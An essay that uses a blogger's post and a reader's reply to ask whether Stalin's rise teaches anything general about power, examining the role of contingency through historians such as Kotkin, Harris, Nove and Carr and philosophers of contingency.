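# Whether powerful individuals in history tell us anything general about power

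## The argument that history happened only once

People have long drawn lessons about power from the lives of powerful people. Power here means the ability to get other people, or the world, to do what one wants. By that measure Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in 1953, is about as extreme an example as history offers. The Dwarkesh Podcast, introducing an interview with his biographer Stephen Kotkin, described him as having power of life and death over everyone across eleven time zones. Some writers conclude from his career that patient administrators beat brilliant orators, and others that one man can wreck a country or that absolute power makes its holder paranoid. Sceptics answer that history ran only once and that some accident could have put another man in Stalin's place, so the actual outcome teaches almost nothing.

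Both positions turned up in a small exchange in May 2026, between a blogger and one of his readers.

### Patel's argument from Stalin

Dwarkesh Patel's *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) starts from a conversation in which Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

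Patel considered a narrower definition of intelligence, something like skill at manipulating abstract concepts, but found that the most powerful people do not have the most of that skill. He guessed, without giving figures, that extreme power might correlate even more weakly with abstract reasoning than with height, and he remarked that physicists do not run the world. The claim that intelligence brings power is therefore true but empty under the broad definition, while under the narrow one it is a factual claim, and the example of actual rulers seems to count against it.

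Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. He thinks games like Diplomacy and Go mislead our intuitions because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and rewarded it. On his account, a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the government gives its head a lot of authority. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones's point that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with that person's income, while national IQ correlates strongly with how nations fare. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had lots of people like him, built a global empire.

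Patel was arguing against a belief about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. He thinks people confuse an AI that is superb at science and technology with an AI that seeks power, and he expected automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one system to outthink the world. His view of the timing has since changed a lot. In November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, and Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reported an interview in which he called an AI takeover "very plausible". His fear is based on the numbers and speed of future AIs as well as their intelligence, so it is at least compatible with the May post's emphasis on groups. Others still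 disagree about the same issues. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that pessimists about AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his own argument requires only that AI models keep getting more intelligent and at some point surpass us.

Most of the readers who answered Patel agreed that rulers are evidence of something but disagreed about what. One pointed out that intelligence can contribute strongly to power without being the only factor, since charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk matter too. Another objected that the definition seems to make the physicist Edward Witten a poor novelist merely because he never had the goal of writing novels. Several turned directly to AI and discussed how copying or constant individual conversation might increase a machine's influence.

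### The reader's reply

A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site wrote that we learn "basically nothing conceptually" from powerful people, historical or current. The reader argued that history happened only once, and that a great many contingencies could have put other highly driven people in charge of the Soviet Union instead of Stalin.

A few terms help in taking that apart. A *case* is one historical episode that somebody uses as evidence, such as the Soviet succession of 1922 to 1929, from which Stalin emerged on top. A *general claim* covers a whole class of cases, for instance that control of appointments usually wins succession struggles. People pass from the one to the other very fast. Patel's reading notes, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *On Kotkin's 2 volumes on Stalin*, contain a nice specimen. He wonders why hardened revolutionaries never struck at Stalin while they still could,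 remembers how OpenAI's board failed to remove its chief executive, and draws the lesson "No half measures." A little further on he asks why collective leadership always decays into one-man rule. (The same notes also ask what would have happened if the Politburo, the party's top committee, had simply accepted one of Stalin's offers to resign, so Patel was well aware of the other side.)

*Contingency* is the dependence of an outcome on events that could easily have gone otherwise. Kotkin gave an example in the AI Podcast interview *Stephen Kotkin*. Hitler became chancellor of Germany in 1933 because traditional conservatives offered him the post, just after his party had lost votes compared with the previous election. Had they not made the offer, German history might have looked very different. Kotkin observed that once people know the result, they interpret every earlier trend as leading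 to it and stop examining the trends that led elsewhere. Contingency also applies to events that didn't happen. *Persecution Complex*, The American Scholar's review of Kotkin's biography of Stalin, highlights his "turning points [that] did not turn". In one, two senior Bolsheviks chose not to use a document, supposedly Lenin's, that called for Stalin's removal.

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Kotkin's best-known one, which appeared in The New York Review of Books, is that if Stalin had died, the chance that the regime would have forced the whole peasantry into collective farms would have been "near zero". The Counterfactual History Review's *The Collectivization Counterfactual* (2014) described the two versions, a death from illness in 1921 and an assassination in 1928, and complained that Kotkin and his publisher were cashing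 in on a fashion for "what if?" thinking. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so anyone who asserts one has to argue from what is known about the people and pressures that would have remained.

Finally, a *reference class* is the set of past cases someone compares with a new one, and the choice of set can reverse the lesson. Patel's notes include two cases that suggest opposite answers to whether moderates should back the lesser of two evils. In Russia, the liberals arguably should have supported Stolypin, an authoritarian prime minister who was at least a reformer, because what came later was worse. In Germany, the conservatives backed Hitler to stop the Communists, believing he was the lesser evil, and he became a dictator.

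With those terms in hand, the reader's argument goes roughly like this:

1. History happened once. The Soviet succession ran a single time, and nobody can run it again to see who wins.
2. Many events along the way could easily have gone otherwise, and some of them would have put another highly driven person in charge.
3. So it was an accident that the winner was Stalin.
4. If the winner was accidental, nothing general about power follows from the case.
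5. The same goes for other powerful people, past and present.
6. So we learn basically nothing conceptually from powerful people.

The reader wrote down only the two opening premises and the conclusion. The lines in between are a reconstruction, but the conclusion does not follow without something like them. The step from "the winner was accidental" to "nothing general follows" is the one that needs testing.

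History did happen only once, but if that alone made it impossible to learn from, we couldn't learn from any shipwreck or bankruptcy either, since each of those also happened only once. People do try to learn from such events. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organizations use infrequent events to interpret their history, and how they balance the need to agree on an interpretation against the need to get it right. The uniqueness of the Soviet succession therefore makes learning from it harder, but whether it makes learning impossible depends on the rest of the argument.

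The premise that other leaders could have won is a respectable historical claim, and Kotkin accepts a version of it. He told the AI Podcast that Lenin's illness was no part of the structure of history, and that with a healthier Lenin, Stalin might never have become the Stalin we know. But the fact that someone else could have won doesn't make Stalin's victory an accident. If Stalin had an eighty per cent chance and his rivals shared the rest, someone else could have won, but calling his victory an accident would be badly misleading. The reader's comment doesn't establish how likely Stalin was to win.

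Kotkin grants all this contingency and still generalizes about power. In the same interview, while discussing how contingent Stalin's rise was, he says that people can get a position by accident but cannot hold it in difficult circumstances without some kind of skill. He may be wrong, but his position seems coherent. A reader who concludes from the role of accident that we can learn nothing general about power therefore needs to give a reason.

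The reader may have used the word "conceptually" to mean only that rulers cannot clarify what power and intelligence *are*, and may agree that rulers offer some evidence about what tends to bring power. If so, the complaint is odd, because clarifying a concept is the task for which a single case can be enough. Patel needed only one very powerful person whom nobody would call the most intelligent human ever to cast doubt on the definition.

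Contingency does affect that use of Stalin, though perhaps not in the way the reader intended. The definition refers to an *ability* to achieve goals, and an ability would show itself over many attempts. Someone who wins a lottery has achieved a goal without being able to win lotteries. So if Stalin's success from 1922 to 1929 was mostly accidental, a defender of the broad definition can say that he was partly just lucky, and that his career makes him look more able than he was. But the defender must then admit that great power is a poor sign of great ability, which is close to Patel's original point.

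### Three things people infer from rulers

When people argue from a ruler, they are usually making a claim about which traits or positions bring power, whether the individual changes what follows, or what power does to the person who has it. "Nothing general" covers all three kinds of claim, but there is no reason to expect an accident to weaken them equally.

The reader's objection clearly weakens at least those explanations that credit a win to the winner's personality, but it may not weaken those that credit the winner's position. If Lenin's stroke, a few weeks after he had made Stalin general secretary of the party, decided the succession, then Stalin's diligence and phenomenal memory are poor evidence that diligence and memory win power, but the advantage of holding that post may be as real as ever. Yet the objection also contains a claim about which traits win power. The reader describes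 the people who could have led the Soviet Union in Stalin's place as "other highly driven people", presumably because the reader thinks that someone without drive would not have got there, whatever the accidents. This may be loose phrasing, but it is hard to say who *could* have won without relying on some belief about what winning takes.

Whether the individual changes what follows is a separate question. If appendicitis could easily have killed Stalin in 1921, and if no other Bolshevik leader would have forced collectivization through, then his chance survival made an enormous difference, and contingency is part of the case for his importance. That conclusion depends on the second condition, which historians dispute. E. H. Carr held that Stalin, more than almost any other great man, shows that circumstances make the man. Kotkin, who quotes him in The New York Review of Books, calls this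 "Utterly, eternally wrong" and argues that Trotsky, for one, would not have done much the same thing. The reader's comment shows only that someone else could have led the Soviet Union, not what that person would have done.

Stalin was general secretary for about three decades, and we can ask what that power did to him even if another man might easily have had the job. Kotkin believes it changed him a good deal. He plays down the beatings of Stalin's childhood and the spying at his seminary (many of the mildest Georgian socialists came out of the same school), and he traces Stalin's suspicion and sense of persecution largely to the political fights of the 1920s, above all those with Trotsky and over the document that called for Stalin's removal. But Kotkin concedes that the surviving sources cannot show whether the persecution complex, if it was one, was old or new. He also thinks that Stalin's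 suspicion closely mirrored that of the whole Bolshevik regime, which saw enemies on every side. Stalin is difficult to use as evidence here because a man can grow paranoid from having power, from fighting for it, or from living among paranoid people, and all three were present in his life at once.

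## How much of Stalin's rise was accident

Someone who says Stalin can teach us nothing about power because his rise was an accident could mean any of three outcomes: that Stalin won, that anyone gained sole control, or that the winner forced the peasants into collective farms. These outcomes had different causes, so an event can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for another.

### From Sverdlov's death to Bukharin's defeat

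The Bolsheviks, the party that Vladimir Lenin led to power in October 1917, had an able administrator before Stalin. Yakov Sverdlov ran the party's organization until he died in 1919, apparently of tuberculosis. Harris (2017) writes in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* that Lenin then relied on Stalin more than on anyone else to bring order to chaotic local government. Stalin worked much as Sverdlov had, setting out who was responsible for what and who answered to whom. Had Sverdlov lived, he would have been an obvious choice for general secretary, the post from which Stalin rose to power, though nobody can say what he would have done with it.

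Stalin had some luck of his own. When he needed surgery for appendicitis in 1921, the doctor gave him a heavy dose of chloroform. Kotkin points out in The New York Review of Books that the same doctor gave a similar dose to the Red Army commander Mikhail Frunze in 1925, and that Frunze died soon after his operation.

In April 1922 Stalin became general secretary. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, the job was to rationalize administration, supervise personnel and enforce decisions through a growing network of party secretaries. Lenin chose Stalin deliberately. Kotkin told the AI Podcast that Stalin carried out difficult assignments without complaint and didn't go off drinking. Lenin was 51, had never had a major stroke, and wanted a right-hand man, not an heir. The secretariat was not a particularly exalted institution at the time,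 as Siegelbaum notes in *Lenin's Succession*, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, ran only a brief notice of the appointment.

Lenin had his first stroke in May, within two months of Stalin's appointment. This looks like the purest accident in Stalin's rise, and it left him managing a party without an active leader, when before he had been assisting one. Lenin's slow decline probably mattered too. He lived until January 1924, and until then Stalin could run the apparatus while his colleagues could hardly campaign to replace Lenin, who might recover. If the stroke had killed Lenin at once, the contest to succeed him would have begun when Stalin had barely settled into the job.

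On the usual account, Lenin dictated notes in December 1922 and January 1923 that were later called his Testament. He condemned Stalin's "hastiness and administrative impulsiveness" in the conflict over absorbing Georgia into the Soviet Union, and in a postscript he called Stalin too rude for his office and asked his comrades to find a way to remove him. He also criticized other leaders, including Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army, whom he faulted for "excessive self-assurance". If this account is right, Stalin was extremely lucky that another stroke ended Lenin's working life in March 1923.

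Kotkin doubts that all the notes were Lenin's. The typescript had no signature or initials, and Kotkin follows the Moscow historian V. A. Sakharov, who argued that Lenin's wife, his secretaries and perhaps Trotsky concocted parts of them. David-Fox (2016), in *The Leader and the System*, a review of two Stalin biographies, counts 43 citations of Sakharov in a single chapter of Kotkin's book. He finds it curious that Kotkin doesn't discuss two very critical assessments of Sakharov or Sakharov's open sympathy for Stalin. The other biographer, Oleg Khlevniuk, a leading authority on the Stalin archives, has no doubt that Lenin moved against Stalin. Khlevniuk asks why a conspirator as cunning as Stalin fell victim to a forgery, and why no top Bolshevik challenged it in the 1920s. David-Fox thinks it would take months in the archives to form an informed opinion, but Kotkin's side seems to have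 the harder questions to answer.

Even if the notes are genuine, Lenin may not have been about to end Stalin's political career. Khlevniuk thinks Lenin was making one of his usual moves to rebalance power among his lieutenants, and that it became momentous only because Lenin then fell silent. Khlevniuk calls it "largely a matter of chance" that Stalin suffered most from it, so chance hurt Stalin here as well as helping him.

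Trotsky, the most famous of Stalin's rivals, was ill in the autumn of 1923. E. H. Carr later used the fever, which Trotsky said he caught while shooting ducks, as an example of accident in history. Harris attributes the illness to malaria and says it lasted much of the year. Trotsky seldom attended the Politburo. He worked at home on plans for industry and turned against the New Economic Policy (NEP), the partial return to markets that Lenin had introduced in 1921. His colleagues came to his flat to negotiate, and in early December they thought they had a compromise. Within days he was publishing articles against the leadership's line. The illness probably hurt him less than one would think from the duck story. Better health would have got him to more meetings, but his colleagues disliked his proposals for reasons of policy, and Kotkin argues that without Lenin, Trotsky could not build a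 faction or divide his enemies, though he could write brilliant polemics.

Trotsky also missed Lenin's funeral in January 1924. Kotkin, quoted in Patel's notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast, says Trotsky might instead have read Lenin's notes aloud on Red Square, flown from factory to factory to rally the workers, and let the leadership arrest him. Kotkin concedes that this would have been difficult. In May, Lev Kamenev read the notes to a closed session of the Central Committee, the body that elected the party's leaders, rather than to the full congress of about 1,300 delegates. Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev had formed a triumvirate with Stalin against Trotsky, and the three sidetracked the issue. This could have gone differently without any accident if Kamenev and Zinoviev had decided that Stalin was the greater danger. Trotsky didn't force the matter either. Patel, in *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin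 became the most powerful dictator in history*, recalls a 1924 speech in which Trotsky told his comrades that the party is always right.

Stalin then offered to resign more than once, and each time his colleagues kept him. Patel's notes compare him with Robert Moses, the New York planner, who used the same tactic on one mayor after another until Governor Rockefeller accepted his resignation. Stalin's colleagues could perhaps have accepted his in 1924, when he still depended on Zinoviev and Kamenev. His later offers were less risky because by then he had more of the votes.

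Stalin then defeated his rivals one group at a time. In November 1924 Trotsky published an essay reminding the party that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed the insurrection of 1917, which is unlikely to have made them more willing to join him. In January 1925 Trotsky lost his post at the head of the Revolutionary Military Council. With Trotsky weakened, the triumvirate fell apart, and by the end of the year Zinoviev and Kamenev were attacking Stalin's claim to leadership. Stalin defeated them in 1926 with the help of Nikolai Bukharin, the editor of *Pravda*. They then joined forces with Trotsky, but too late, and the party expelled all three in 1927. The following year Stalin turned on Bukharin, who lost his seat on the Politburo in 1929.

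An earlier alliance between any two of these groups might have stopped him. But one group after another made the same mistake, so it is hard to attribute it to luck. Each seems to have thought its current enemy more dangerous than its ally.

### What did not depend on luck

By the time Lenin fell ill, a Bolshevik leader who lost an argument had few places to turn for support. No other party could compete for power, and in 1921 the Bolsheviks banned factions (organized groups inside the party with their own platforms). A leader could still object in a meeting, but once he gathered supporters, the majority could accuse him of breaking the ban and punish him. This helped whoever had the majority, which at first meant Zinoviev and Kamenev as much as Stalin. The historian Leonard Schapiro thought Lenin had largely marked out the communist autocracy by 1922.

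Stalin also had the secretariat. The historian Robert Daniels described its advantages as a "circular flow of power":

1. The general secretary appoints the secretaries who run the provincial party organizations.
2. Those secretaries influence who goes to the party congress as a delegate.
3. The delegates elect the Central Committee.
4. The Central Committee chooses the top leadership and keeps the general secretary in his post.

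Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, summarizes the supposed bargain in which Stalin gave the secretaries their jobs and security of tenure in return for their votes. If this is right, his victory was not very accidental once he was General Secretary and Lenin could no longer govern. It would also be a good example of the general claim that whoever controls appointments usually wins succession struggles.

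Stalin's early obscurity fits this explanation. According to *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, the public hardly knew him in the early 1920s, and ordinary party members didn't know him well either. Nikita Khrushchev told the party congress of 1956 that 99 per cent of those present had heard very little about Stalin before 1924. Since Stalin had power before he was well known, he presumably got it from his office and not from a popular following.

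But Harris found little sign of the bargain in the secretariat's records, and very little evidence that Stalin used the secretariat to appoint people because they were loyal to him. The party had grown from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the middle of the 1920s, and the secretariat could barely cope with finding officials for it. It mostly assigned people "completely blindly".

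He thinks the provincial secretaries had their own reasons for voting as they did. Many worked in places where officials feuded so badly that work stopped, and the preferred remedy was to transfer the people involved. Trotsky wanted members to elect every party committee, with no appointments from above. That might have worked in Moscow or Petrograd, but in a province with poorly educated members and hardly any experienced administrators it seemed likely to end in disaster, so the secretaries backed the Politburo majority. They also disliked how Trotsky's repeated disputes interrupted their work, and they raised few objections when the party expelled him.

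Officials don't always write down that they are promoting a friend, so a shortage of documents can't rule out favouritism, and Siegelbaum still describes Stalin as bringing trusted supporters into the central apparatus. The secretaries' interests explain Trotsky's defeat much better than they explain why Stalin, rather than Zinoviev, prevailed among the people who defeated him. Even so, the evidence makes the usual lesson about appointments look weaker. Perhaps the leader who won was the one who protected officials from the members below them, which would be a different general lesson about power.

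### Office, skill or shared interests

Trotsky gave Stalin's abilities little credit. In his biography of Stalin, unfinished when a Soviet agent killed him in 1940, he argued that the party machine had created Stalin and not the other way round. This view suited Trotsky, who had lost to Stalin. Trotsky also wrote that he had foreseen the dictatorship and tried to stop it. Harris complains that many historians have largely accepted his accounts, although the archives make them look "more than a little self-serving". Harris thinks Trotsky demanded elections in 1923 mainly to rally ordinary members against the leadership.

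Kotkin also starts with Stalin's post, which he says combined with Lenin's stroke to create a "very uneven playing field". But he thinks that Stalin's rivals would have pushed a less capable man aside, and he rates Stalin's abilities and resolve far above Trotsky's. He told the AI Podcast that Stalin won followers because communists saw him as a true believer and Russian patriots saw him as a defender of the state. Harris replies that focusing on one man's actions and intentions grossly simplifies what happened.

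These explanations imply different outcomes if someone else had held the post. If the party machine gave Stalin his power, another general secretary would have done about as well. If Kotkin is right, a mediocre one would have lost. On Harris's account, the provinces would have supported almost any leadership that promised them stability. None of these explanations attributes much of the struggle after 1922 to chance. The most accidental events came early, and they determined who held the post and when Lenin could no longer supervise him.

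### Whether anyone would have ruled alone

Explaining why Stalin beat Trotsky doesn't explain why the party ended up with a single ruler. Khlevniuk thinks the collective leadership of the mid-1920s was flexible and fairly well balanced, with agencies that had some autonomy and interest groups that compromised. David-Fox suspects this view is a little too favorable. Khlevniuk also thinks Stalin destroyed this system deliberately, and that his heirs began restoring it within days of his death in 1953. If so, one-man rule owed a lot to Stalin himself. The return of collective leadership is only modest evidence for this, though, because the men who restored it had spent decades fearing Stalin and had an unusually strong reason to avoid another ruler like him.

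The economist Alec Nove argued in a 1962 essay, later the opening chapter of his book *Was Stalin Really Necessary?* (1964), that the pressure for a single ruler came from the party's plans. Once the party had decided on very fast industrialization, he thought, it had to impose sacrifices on a hostile population. That required strict obedience, an end to debate, and a hard dictator in undisputed command, though not necessarily Stalin.

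Nove argues that the policy created the need for a dictator, while Kotkin thinks carrying it out required Stalin in particular. The policy and the dictatorship probably strengthened each other. Kotkin told Patel that the regime needed a huge secret police to subdue the peasants, and that it built this force while subduing them.

### Collectivization without Stalin

In the 1920s the peasants owned the land in practice, though not in law. In the autumn of 1927 bad weather and poor harvests reduced grain deliveries to the cities. According to Historical Materialism's *Revisiting the Peasant Question*, the shortfall split the leadership. From January 1928 Stalin's side repeatedly took grain at gunpoint from the richer peasants, the kulaks, while Bukharin, the premier Alexei Rykov and the trade union leader Mikhail Tomsky formed a rival camp. By 1933 Stalin had forced collectivization on villages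 and steppes with more than 100 million inhabitants. Five to seven million people died in the famine, and the number of horses fell from 35 million to 17 million.

Kotkin puts the chance of collectivization without Stalin at "near zero", although he says that Stalin had disliked NEP no more than Trotsky had and that almost no Bolshevik of consequence could accept the market. He thinks Stalin was different because he kept going through mass rebellion and starvation, even when officials told him to his face that a catastrophe was unfolding. DeLong (2025), in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalinism as (Mostly) Politics & (Lessly) Psychopathology*, similarly asks whether anyone else would have "gone all the way". Kotkin also denies that the Soviet Union needed collectivization. Mussolini ran a dictatorship alongside private industry. Collectivization doubled the Soviet state's grain procurements at once,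 but the harvests shrank.

Nove agreed that other solutions existed but thought the Bolsheviks could not have chosen them. He compared them to a rabbi, who isn't free to eat a ham sandwich because he would then no longer be a rabbi. Bukharin's gradual approach relied on letting the kulaks, the most efficient producers, expand. All the Bolshevik leaders found that unacceptable, including Bukharin, apart from some lapses. Nove thought Stalin probably had a real majority of the party behind him, so one man could not bear all the responsibility. In his London Review of Books article *Starving the Ukraine*, the historian J. Arch Getty likewise attributes the abrupt change of 1929 to the party leadership.

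But Nove held Stalin personally responsible for a great deal. Stalin was surely behind the orders to collectivize at speed, deport the kulaks and seize all livestock. By 1938 three quarters of all cows were back in private hands, which Nove took as proof of a catastrophic mistake. He thought the purges of the later 1930s were entirely unnecessary. He suspected that Lenin would have recoiled from forced collectivization, and admitted that nobody could say without much more research whether a moderate policy like Bukharin's was impossible.

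Nove and Kotkin disagree less than they seem to, because Nove distinguished what was necessary from what was inevitable. Eighteenth-century Poland, for example, needed drastic constitutional reform to survive as an independent state, but it didn't reform and didn't survive. Nove argued similarly that if the Bolsheviks were to stay in power and industrialize quickly, they had to use a lot of force. Kotkin can accept that, since he thinks that without Stalin the regime would probably have turned into something else or collapsed.

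They still disagree about what the party would have done without him. Kotkin seems to have the better argument, because majority support for a harsh policy in 1928 doesn't show that the majority would have persisted with it through a famine. But his "near zero" is a judgement, not a calculation, and it's a very confident one about a party in which, by his own account, almost everyone hated markets. He also applies it to two rather different situations. If an assassin had killed Stalin in the summer of 1928, when a determined attacker could have reached him, Bukharin's camp would have been in a good position to stop the seizures. If appendicitis had killed him in 1921, the succession might have gone to Trotsky, Zinoviev or someone now largely forgotten, and it is much harder to guess what that person would have done when the grain ran short.

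On this evidence, the main turning points bear on the three outcomes roughly as follows.

| Turning point | What could have gone otherwise | Whether Stalin wins | Whether anyone rules alone | Whether the winner collectivizes by force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlov's death, 1919 | He lives and takes the secretary's post | Large effect | Little effect | Depends on who wins instead |
| Stalin's appendicitis, 1921 | He dies | Decisive | Unclear | Large effect, if Kotkin is right |
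| Ban on factions, 1921 | The party tolerates organized opposition | Some effect | Large effect | Some effect, since critics could organize |
| Stalin's appointment, April 1922 | Lenin picks someone else | Large effect | Little effect | Depends on who wins instead |
| Lenin's first stroke, May 1922 | Lenin stays healthy | Large effect | Some effect | Large effect, if Nove is right about Lenin |
| Lenin's notes, 1922 to 1924 | Lenin acts on them, or the congress does | Large effect | Unclear | Depends on who wins instead |
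| Trotsky's illness, 1923 | He is well enough to attend meetings | Small effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Stalin's offers to resign | His colleagues accept one in 1924 | Large effect | Some effect | Depends on who wins instead |
| Alliances, 1923 to 1928 | His rivals combine earlier | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect, if Bukharin's side gains |
| Bad harvest, 1927 | Better weather | Little effect | Little effect | Some effect, at least on timing |
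| Threat of assassination, 1928 | Someone kills Stalin | Ends a lead he already has | Some effect | Large effect |

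## What contingency means, and whether someone else would have taken Stalin's place

Lenin's first stroke, in May 1922, was a turning point in Stalin's rise because it might easily not have happened then and because much depended on it. The philosopher of biology John Beatty distinguishes these two kinds of contingency. As *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) summarizes him, an event is contingent *per se* if it might not have happened, or might have happened differently, and it is contingent *upon* an earlier event if it causally depends on that event. If A led to B1 but could have led to B2 instead, and B1 then led to C1, B1 is contingent per se and C1 is contingent upon B1.

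Whether an event could easily have gone differently is a separate question from how much depended on it. The weather of 1927 could easily have been better, but if the cities would have run short of grain a year or two later anyway, not much depended on it. A lot probably did depend on the ban on factions, but Lenin pushed it through during the Kronstadt revolt of 1921, when the party badly wanted unity, so a slight change of circumstances would probably not have prevented it.

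### Replaying the tape

Beatty drew the distinction to make sense of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. Gould expected a radically different result. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) finds two claims in this: the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and different starting points lead to different outcomes even in the same environment. For example, whales and fish both live in water and have no legs, but whales still have the small pelvises of their four-legged ancestors. By contrast, a marble released anywhere inside the lip of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started. Beatty combines the two claims by saying that in a historically contingent sequence, the earlier states are necessary for the outcome,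 or nearly so, but don't guarantee it.

Stalin's appointment as general secretary fits this definition well. He probably needed the post to win, but he could still have lost with it. Trotsky's defeat looks more like the marble. So many people in the party had reasons to oppose him that he would probably have lost from quite a few starting positions, even if he had not gone duck shooting.

There are two ways to run such a thought experiment, and Beatty, in the blog post *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, thinks people often pick the wrong one. They go back, change some small thing, and follow the consequences. Gould, on Beatty's reading, mainly wanted to go back, change nothing, and see whether chance alone would produce a different outcome. If we only change the starting point, we never ask whether the original event was a matter of luck. For example, if we suppose that Stalin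 had died when he had appendicitis in 1921, we can ask how much depended on his survival, but not how likely he was to die. For that we would want to know how often patients survived as much chloroform as he was given, and Frunze's death after a similar dose is weak evidence.

Nobody can replay the 1920s, but biologists have done something similar with bacteria. Beatty describes an experiment in which Richard Lenski and his collaborators started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in identical environments. Their food included citrate, which the bacteria could not use. After 30,000 generations none of the populations had evolved the ability to use it, but by 31,500 generations one had. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and run its evolution again. The ability evolved repeatedly. By that stage the lineage had become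 unusually likely to evolve the final changes needed to use citrate, while the other eleven populations had not, despite starting out the same.

So an outcome can be uncertain at one date and nearly settled at a later one. The Soviet succession was probably like this. Replays from 1921 might produce several different winners, while replays from January 1928, after the party had expelled Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev, would mostly produce Stalin. The reader who commented on Patel's post that other people could have ended up in charge of the Soviet Union didn't specify a date.

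### How contingent, and under what description

In *Historical Contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treats contingency as a matter of degree. She suggests that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. *Necessity and Possibility in Science* calls this the most prevalent approach in the epistemology of the historical sciences. We can use it without settling whether the world is deterministic. Lenin's stroke had physical causes, and perhaps they made it unavoidable, but the succession could still have been extremely sensitive to it. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* poses much the same question in terms of paths, asking whether all or most of the possible routes converge on where we actually ended up.

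Whether someone else would have taken Stalin's place depends on how we describe the place. Beatty's discussion of Gould uses an example from a study by Jonathan Losos and colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of the four islands, but the same types of lizard occur on all of them. Each island has, for example, a short-legged lizard that creeps along twigs and a longer-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground. It looks highly contingent which species lives on the twigs of Jamaica, but rather predictable that a short-legged, slow-moving lizard lives there.

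In the Soviet case, too, "Stalin rules the Soviet Union in 1930" is a much more fragile outcome than "one Bolshevik rules it", which is more fragile than "the Bolsheviks rule it". *Historical Necessity* (Northcott 2026) also defines necessity through causal sensitivity, and concludes that necessity must be relative to something and belongs to historical explanations rather than to history itself. That seems right, and it means that "Stalin's rise was an accident" is incomplete until its author says which outcome the accident produced.

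People can make any outcome seem inevitable by describing it vaguely enough (*somebody* was going to govern Russia), or accidental by describing it in enough detail. Anyone arguing about inevitability should therefore fix the description first, and have a reason to care about it. For example, someone interested in how regimes concentrate power has a reason to care whether one man ended up in control, while someone whose family starved in Ukraine has a reason to care about what that man did.

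### Carr on Trotsky's fever and Robinson's cigarettes

E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, made the best-known argument that there is nothing to learn from accidents. In *What Is History?* (1961), he lists some famous ones. Antony lost the battle of Actium because he was infatuated with Cleopatra. King Alexander of Greece died of a monkey bite in 1920, and Churchill blamed the bite for a quarter of a million deaths in the events that followed. Trotsky caught a fever while shooting ducks.

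Carr thinks such accidents have causes, and describes them as one chain of causes colliding with the chain the historian is mainly trying to follow. He also thinks they can be important. Marx had suggested that chance only speeds history up or slows it down, and that one accident compensates for another. Carr calls this juggling with words and sees no reason why some other accident should automatically make up for Lenin's early death.

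Carr then tells a story about a road accident. Jones is driving home drunk from a party, in a car with bad brakes, when he hits and kills Robinson at a blind corner. Robinson was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. An inquiry might reasonably blame the drink, the brakes or the corner. Two men argue instead that Robinson's wish for cigarettes caused his death, because he would be alive if he hadn't run out. Carr agrees that he would be alive, but still rejects their explanation, because we can reduce road deaths by dealing with drunk drivers, bad brakes and blind corners, but not by stopping people from smoking.

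Carr concludes that we can generalize from what he calls rational causes, because they could also operate in other countries and periods. Accidental causes, he says, are unique and "teach no lessons and lead to no conclusions". He counts Lenin's death as an accidental cause in the Soviet struggles of the 1920s. The causes he counts as rational are disputes over the pace of industrialization, the problem of getting peasants to grow grain for the towns, and even the leaders' personal ambitions.

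This counts against the reader's argument, although Carr agrees with half of it. When one cause of an event is accidental, we can still learn from the others. Robinson was there by chance, but investigators can still learn something about drunk driving.

But Carr's distinction may reflect only what interests us, rather than a real difference between causes. He admits that we call a cause rational when knowing about it serves some purpose, and that this involves value judgements. A town planner studying why people cross that road at night might care a good deal about Robinson's errand. The historian Richard Evans, in the Institute of Historical Research's *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr*, says it always seemed wrong to him that historians should care only about causes that help make future policy. Many causes that are not accidental have no bearing on any policy today.

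*History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr*, a post on a University of Turku blog, gives a good answer. Our interests decide which question we ask, but once we have asked why people die on the roads, they don't decide which causes produce deaths in a wide range of situations. A drunk driver might well have killed somebody else if Robinson had stayed at home, whereas Robinson would very probably have lived if he had gone for cigarettes on a night when everyone was sober. This rescues most of Carr's argument, but not all of it, because how widely a cause applies still depends on how we describe it. "Robinson ran out of cigarettes" applies almost nowhere, but "pedestrians cross at a blind corner because the shop is on the other side" might apply to many English towns.

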